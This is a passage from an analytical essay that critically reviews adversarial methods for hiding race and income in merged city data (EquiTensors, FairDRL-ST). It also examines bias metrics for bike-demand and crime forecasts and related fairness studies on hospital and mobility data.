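A failed detector shows only that one network, trained in one way, could not recover the map, so the information may still be there. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary until the adversary did no better than chance at guessing the writers' demographic traits. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same encoded sentences, did substantially better than chance. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization,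 Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem with logistic regression, a very simple detector that only weights and adds up the numbers in a representation.

Yan and Howe trained their detector separately as a precaution, and one of their comparisons shows why this mattered. They built a rival model that updates its encoder and internal detector in a single step. Training raised the internal detector's error, but a separate detector could still reconstruct both maps with an error of 0.002 or less.

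But the separate detector has the same architecture as the adversary that the encoder learned to defeat, so other kinds of detector might find what it misses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes tests with several kinds for this reason. On one dataset, a neural network was right 52.9% of the time and a method that compares each case with its nearest neighbours was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the most common answer. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, conclude that existing methods for erasing attributes remain vulnerable to nonlinear detectors, which can use combinations of features that a weighted sum misses.

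Yan and Howe's training of the detector raises a further doubt. Yan describes cutting the representation into 24-hour slices and training the detector to draw the same Seattle map from each, and mentions no neighbourhoods set aside for testing. The detector's error of 0.001 is about a tenth of a percentage point, and bus stops and house prices are unlikely to predict the racial make-up of an unfamiliar district so precisely. The detector probably learned to recognise each cell by its mixture of slopes, streets and shops, and memorised the share of white residents there.

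The right answer was the same every time, so the detector could have memorized it. Its tiny error before hiding is therefore weak evidence that the merged data would reveal race in a place the detector had never seen. Its large error after hiding is more impressive, because the detector failed even though memorizing would have been enough. Training it on half of Seattle and testing it on the other half would show whether it had memorized the answer or found a real statistical link.

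The detector was also given at most one day of data at a time, whereas someone using the released data would have more than five years of it. If each hour's numbers contain a faint trace of the race map, averaging a cell's numbers over all 45,960 hours would cancel much of the hourly fluctuation and make the trace easier to detect. Yan and Howe don't report testing this.

Hiding race or income in an EquiTensor is meant to stop a forecasting model from picking it up by accident. It doesn't keep the information secret, because the grid keeps its geography and census figures are public, so anyone can still look up who lives in a cell. Howe overstated the effect when he told Government Technology that the learned features come closer to describing the city as people would like it to be than as it is. If a poorer district has no bike lanes, weakening the link between bike lanes and income in the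 data doesn't build any, and it may make a forecast less realistic about where people can ride.

### One attribute at a time

Each EquiTensor hides only one attribute, so an agency worried about both race and income would have to train two, and a developer would have to choose between them. Either version may still reveal the attribute it doesn't hide, so a developer who used both together could reintroduce information about race and income.

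Yan proposes using one adversary for each sensitive attribute and combining their errors in a weighted sum, but warns that this might remove too much useful information. This is a real risk in a city where race, income, house prices and transport all follow similar geographic patterns. FairST handled race, age and education together but lost accuracy as a result.

### A later method that separates sensitive information

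*FairDRL-ST* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of the EquiTensor encoder but splits its output into two parts, one meant to hold everything related to the sensitive attribute and the other everything else. A generator produces an imitation of the demographic map from the sensitive part, and a discriminator learns to distinguish it from the real map, which pushes the sensitive part to retain the sensitive information. A predictor estimates the map from the non-sensitive part, and training penalises accurate estimates. The decoder rebuilds the original data from the non-sensitive part and the true map, as in an EquiTensor.

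Training Zhao and colleagues' FairDRL-ST requires demographic data for every cell, because the true sensitive attribute goes into the decoder, the discriminator and the formula that scores the predictor. They say that their method removes the need for sensitive group labels, but this is true only in the sense that it doesn't need a rule for sorting cells into advantaged and disadvantaged. FairST's individual penalty and EquiTensors can also do without such a rule. Zhuang and colleagues' method for Chicago, by contrast, trains without any demographic data.

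The researchers tested FairDRL-ST on New York taxi trips and on Citi Bike, the city's shared-bike system. Their taxi results for earlier methods are not reliable. They give eight RFG and IFG figures in total for EquiTensors and for FairST with a penalty. Seven of these match, to two decimal places, figures that Yan had published for FairST on Seattle's bikes. One pair, 10.63 and 3.36, appears in the Seattle table in the previous section. Three of the seven are listed for EquiTensors, which is a different method from FairST. Matches like these between two cities and two services could hardly be a coincidence, and the paper does not explain them.

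The Citi Bike results do not have this problem:

| Citi Bike | MAE | RFG | IFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trips | – | 79.84 | 55.43 |
| FairST, no penalty | 1.17 | 72.52 | 50.68 |
| FairST, individual penalty | 1.25 | 36.80 | 20.18 |
| EquiTensor, nine context features | 1.14 | 40.35 | 22.56 |
| FairDRL-ST | 1.13 | 32.16 | 23.28 |

FairDRL-ST had the smallest RFG and the lowest MAE, but its IFG was slightly larger than those of the EquiTensor and FairST with an individual penalty. The differences in MAE and IFG between FairDRL-ST and the EquiTensor are small, and Zhao and colleagues report only one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs. Splitting the representation helped less than the predictor, which alone lowered the RFG to 34.32, although with a higher MAE of 1.29.

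Zhao and colleagues also argue that methods like FairST, which put a fairness measure into the training loss, may overcompensate and lose accuracy. In the table, the individual penalty did raise FairST's error from 1.17 to 1.25, but the evidence for overcompensation is weaker. They say negative correlations between predicted demand and a district's demographics may be a sign of reverse bias, but for FairST with the individual penalty the correlation was only −0.10, slightly closer to zero than the 0.13 in the recorded trips. The negative RFG that the same penalty produced in Austin is a better example, although the IFG there stayed positive.

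Zhao and colleagues judged fairness only by the forecasts. They don't report testing whether a separate detector could reconstruct the demographic map from the non-sensitive part, so it is unknown how well FairDRL-ST hides the attribute.

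## Does combining data sources spread demographic bias?

The case for EquiTensors depends on Yan and Howe's claim that discrimination has biased urban data. They say house prices reflect discriminatory development policies, public safety data reflect racist policing, and transport data reflect policies that favoured wealthy neighbourhoods, so models that use these sources make unfair predictions and deepen the inequality. In August 2021, Howe told Government Technology that redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in neighbourhoods because of who lived there, still influences house prices and racial demographics a century later. "We can't allow predictive models to propagate these signals," he said.

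The conference paper says that external data "can" reinforce discrimination. Yan's dissertation says that they "will almost always" do so. Either version combines three statements that need separate evidence:

- City datasets contain traces of race or income.
- Adding those datasets to a forecast widens the gap between groups.
- Removing race or income from the datasets first narrows the gap again.

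The first claim is the easiest to accept. Zhao and colleagues repeat it, and their map of Munich shows far more bike-sharing stations in central and affluent areas. But Howe went too far in saying that all city data reflect historical discrimination. The weather and air-quality datasets in an EquiTensor don't vary across Seattle, so a model can't use them to identify rich cells. Hills differ between cells and may well correlate with income, but planners didn't create them. A model can learn a correlation with income whether or not discrimination caused it.

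### Measuring which way a forecast leans

To test the other two statements, Yan and Howe compared forecasting errors between groups. The residual difference (RD) adds up prediction minus recorded value for each cell over the whole test period, averages the totals within each group, and subtracts the disadvantaged group's average from the advantaged group's:

$$\text{RD} = \frac{1}{|G^+|}\sum_{i \in G^+}\sum_t (\hat{y}_{i,t} - y_{i,t}) - \frac{1}{|G^-|}\sum_{i \in G^-}\sum_t (\hat{y}_{i,t} - y_{i,t})$$

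Here $|G^+|$ and $|G^-|$ are the numbers of cells in each group. The positive residual difference (PRD) is the same comparison using only overestimates. The negative residual difference (NRD) uses only underestimates, counted as positive amounts, so RD = PRD − NRD.

Take one high-income cell and one low-income cell over two hours:

| | Error, hour 1 | Error, hour 2 | Total error | Overestimates | Underestimates |
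|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income cell | +3 | −1 | +2 | 3 | 1 |
| Low-income cell | +1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | | | RD = 5 | PRD = 2 | NRD = −3 |

The positive RD means that the forecast is skewed towards the high-income cell compared with the records. If the forecast is for bike trips, the low-income cell may get too few bikes. For crime reports, the concern is a negative RD, because a forecast skewed towards non-white neighbourhoods may lead to more policing there. Yan and Howe therefore look at NRD for bikes, because the harm comes from underestimates, and at PRD for crime, because it comes from overestimates.

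### Adding external data

The table gives each model's average over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The groups are high-income and low-income cells for bikes, and white and non-white cells for crime, labelled by comparison with the city average as in FairST. None of these models removes information about race or income.

| | Bikes, RD | Bikes, NRD | Crime, RD | Crime, PRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
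| No external data | 8.7 (20.5) | −152.0 (10.2) | −23.1 (3.6) | −27.7 (1.9) |
| Oracle model | 73.3 (29.7) | −180.1 (17.8) | −12.0 (5.9) | −20.3 (4.3) |
| PCA | 55.3 (36.6) | −181.6 (21.5) | −13.0 (3.6) | −20.2 (3.5) |
| One encoder for all datasets | 75.1 (35.8) | −183.2 (21.7) | −12.5 (3.2) | −20.3 (2.4) |
| Core model | 58.4 (19.1) | −172.1 (9.3) | −8.9 (5.9) | −17.9 (4.3) |
| Core model with adaptive weighting | 32.2 (13.6) | −160.3 (7.9) | −5.6 (7.2) | −15.2 (5.1) |

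The bike results fit the claim. RD rose from 8.7 to 73.3 with the oracle's hand-picked data, an increase of about four times its standard error, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain it. The bias is small in practical terms. The dissertation reports a test period of 1,464 hours (61 days) for the Seattle bike data. If Yan and Howe used the same period here, an RD of 73.3 comes to 0.05 trips per cell per hour, or 1.2 a day, while the average error is 0.38 trips per cell per hour.

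For crime, by contrast, every model with external data had an RD and a PRD closer to zero than the model without it. Yan acknowledges in the dissertation that external features reduced the bias in this case. The conference paper includes the same figures, but its conclusion that external features may introduce additional bias is based only on the bike results. Neither work gives the length of the crime test period, so that gap per hour is unknown.

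The inputs make the claim even harder to support. The bike oracle used precipitation, pressure, temperature, slopes and bike lanes. It did not use house prices, so Howe's example of redlining cannot explain why its RD rose. Of the five inputs, only bike lanes are decided by a city. The models that used all 23 datasets, including house prices, had about the same RD as the oracle or lower. The crime oracle did use house prices, and its gap shrank.

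A direct test would be to train the same forecasting model with and without house prices and compare the gaps. Yan proposes building EquiTensors from different subsets of the data, but the purpose is to find out whether more data make them more useful.

The FairST experiments also tested this, using predicted demand per person instead of errors. In Seattle, external data reduced the region-based gap for race. Weather alone cut it by 12%, and slopes and bike lanes alone by 8%. In Austin, external data widened the gap, but it was still no larger than the gap in the recorded rides, so the model may have become better at reproducing an existing difference.

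These results support the claim that combining data sources can spread demographic bias, but contradict the claim that it almost always does. External data might matter more when a forecast has little other data to use. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* argues that a model forecasting demand at a new bike station, which has no trip history, will predict high demand near transit and shops and low demand in areas without them, even if just as many people there want a bike. Yan and Howe's models, by contrast, always had trip data from the previous week.

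For bikes, Yan reads the NRD of −152.0 as a sign that the model without external data underestimates demand more in low-income areas. That is correct, but since RD = PRD − NRD, the model's PRD must be about −143, so it also *over*estimates demand more in those areas, by nearly as much. Perhaps those cells have more trips and therefore larger errors of both kinds. RD is a better guide than NRD to which group a forecast favours.

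### Does hiding the attribute close the gap?

Yan and Howe hid income for the bike forecast and race for the crime forecast, at three settings of λ, the weight on hiding.

| | Bikes, RD: core model | Bikes, RD: adaptive weighting | Crime, PRD: core model | Crime, PRD: adaptive weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 58.4 (19.1) | 32.2 (13.6) | −17.9 (4.3) | −15.2 (5.1) |
| λ = 0.6 | 23.1 (25.6) | −5.3 (18.3) | −14.3 (3.0) | −14.6 (2.1) |
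| λ = 1.0 | 15.2 (32.5) | 11.2 (43.6) | −7.8 (7.0) | −9.2 (4.7) |
| λ = 2.0 | 6.3 (28.0) | 28.4 (32.9) | −9.3 (4.4) | −14.9 (3.5) |

With the core model, hiding worked largely as Yan and Howe had hoped. At λ = 2, the RD for bikes fell to 6.3, about the same as without external data, and the PRD for crime fell by roughly half.

With adaptive weighting, the same setting reduced the disparities only slightly, with RD for bikes going from 32.2 to 28.4 and PRD for crime from −15.2 to −14.9. Yet the detector's error in recovering income was about the same for this version (0.113) as for the core version (0.112). At λ = 0.6 the error was only 0.052, so more information about income remained, but the average RD was closer to zero. An agency therefore can't infer that forecasts built on its data will be fair because a detector fails to recover income from that data.

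Adaptive weighting, which was meant to balance the datasets, also cut RD for bikes from 58.4 to 32.2 before anything was hidden. Some of the apparent fairness effect may be a side effect of how the network learns.

Yan calls the evidence that fairness carries over into later forecasts "only suggestive" and offers several reasons for the variation between runs. One is that the metrics are imprecise and depend on the threshold that divides the groups. The threshold can affect the size of a gap, but it was the same in all five runs, so it can't explain why they differed. Yan's other explanation, that the forecasting models weren't trained to reduce RD or NRD, is more convincing. A model that relies heavily on income may pick up and amplify whatever trace is left. Small differences also add up. A standard deviation of 28 over 1,464 hours is only 0.02 trips per cell per hour, and two networks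 with nearly the same average error could easily differ by that much.

Even with a perfect EquiTensor, the bike model would still use its own trip records and the crime model its own crime reports. Yan says a fair representation therefore cannot guarantee fair predictions. In the dissertation, Yan suggests combining EquiTensors with other methods, such as adjusting a model's predictions after training, but did not test any combination.

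### When the records themselves are biased

Crime is the harder of the two cases, because RD measures a forecast's errors against recorded crime rather than actual crime. Suppose people commit 50 drug offences in each of two neighbourhoods. Officers patrol the non-white one heavily and record 40 offences there, but record only 20 in the white one. A forecast of 40 and 20 has no errors, so RD, PRD and NRD are all zero, although the difference comes entirely from the patrols. A forecast of 50 and 50 would match the actual offences, but its errors against the records are +10 and +30, which gives an RD of 20 and makes it unfair by this measure.

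The smaller crime gaps in Yan and Howe's tables therefore mean that the forecasts differed from Seattle's crime reports more evenly. They don't show whether following those forecasts would treat neighbourhoods fairly.

Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction* (2018) suggests estimating true crime from surveys that ask people whether they have been victims, though only for larger areas.
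- *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) builds under-reporting into a model that uses past crimes and people's movements to predict whether a census tract will have a crime the next day.
- *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates policing in Baltimore, with a set probability that anyone reports a crime. It measures fairness by the share of police that Black and white neighbourhoods receive and by the number of police relative to crime.

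In the Baltimore simulation, PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction tool, had the smallest racial gap in police share in 62.5% of scenarios. A method that maps long-term crime hot spots had the largest gap in 75%. Yan cites earlier research in which PredPol reinforced the bias in police records. Both findings can be true, because the fairest of several methods can still be unfair. Comparing the methods' errors against police records could not have shown whether PredPol reinforces the bias in those records.

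### Gaps in coverage

Merged data can also mislead when a dataset covers some neighbourhoods better than others. Howe and colleagues say this uneven coverage undermines trust in the results. If a poor district without house price data lies between two rich ones, an EquiTensor's local averaging will give it the prices of its neighbours, and hiding income afterwards would not correct that mistake.

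The study of phone records in ten cities found that the problem is common in data about people's movements. *A fairness assessment of mobility-based COVID-19 case prediction models* (2022) hypothesizes that such data capture less about older, poorer, less educated and rural people, which makes forecasts of infections less accurate where they live. Merging phone data with a complete census would bring that weakness into the result.

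In *Adapting to Skew*, Han and Howe (2023) developed a better way to fill gaps in data. They divided New York into a 64 by 64 grid, removed irregular patches from hourly maps of taxi and bike trips, and trained a network to restore them. On taxi data, a network that processed five hours at a time had an error of 0.72, compared with 1.26 for filling each cell with its usual value for that hour.

The improvement was uneven. A network given one hour of data at a time consistently underestimated trips in the suburbs and overestimated them in dense areas. Giving it five hours reduced both errors, but it still underestimated suburban trips. Most of the city has few trips, so a network can achieve a low overall error by predicting close to zero. Han and Howe countered this by removing patches mainly from busy areas during training, which forced the network to learn those areas properly. In a test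 on two weeks of February 2016, this cut the error around Penn Station from 33.5 to 19.3. But it raised the error from 1.6 to 2.3 at the airport and from 0.7 to 0.8 in Astoria, a quieter part of Queens, where using the usual value for the hour gave an error of 0.4.

Han and Howe did not compare demographic groups, and an area with little recorded demand is not necessarily poor. But if an operator filled gaps this way and used the result to place vehicles, demand in such areas would tend to look even lower than it is.

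### Evidence from hospital and phone data

The most careful recent test of how combining datasets affects fairness comes from medicine. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

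The effect depended on the group and the hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but usually reduced it for patients recorded as "other". For Black patients, adding data from the best choice of hospital raised accuracy by 4.2% on average, and adding data from the worst lowered it by 4.1%. Picking the best and worst of a dozen results exaggerates the range because some will be extreme by chance. The median change was a 0.6% gain.

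Changes in accuracy for a group tracked whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in that group. This is close to what RD measures, since both depend on whether predictions for a group are too high or too low overall. Choosing data with a higher share of patients from the group, or from more similar hospitals, did not reliably improve accuracy for that group.

Tan and colleagues added patients, whereas an EquiTensor adds variables about the same places, so their results can't confirm or refute Yan and Howe's claim. The results do make it less surprising that external data widened one gap in Seattle and narrowed another.

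Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, worked with data closer to Yan and Howe's. They audited models that predict where a person will go next and traced large differences in accuracy between racial groups to the underlying dataset. The records did not include race, so they used census data to infer each user's likely racial group. They then considered group membership when choosing which data to add at each stage of collection. This reduced the total disparity by up to 40% with little loss of accuracy and without hiding any information from the model.
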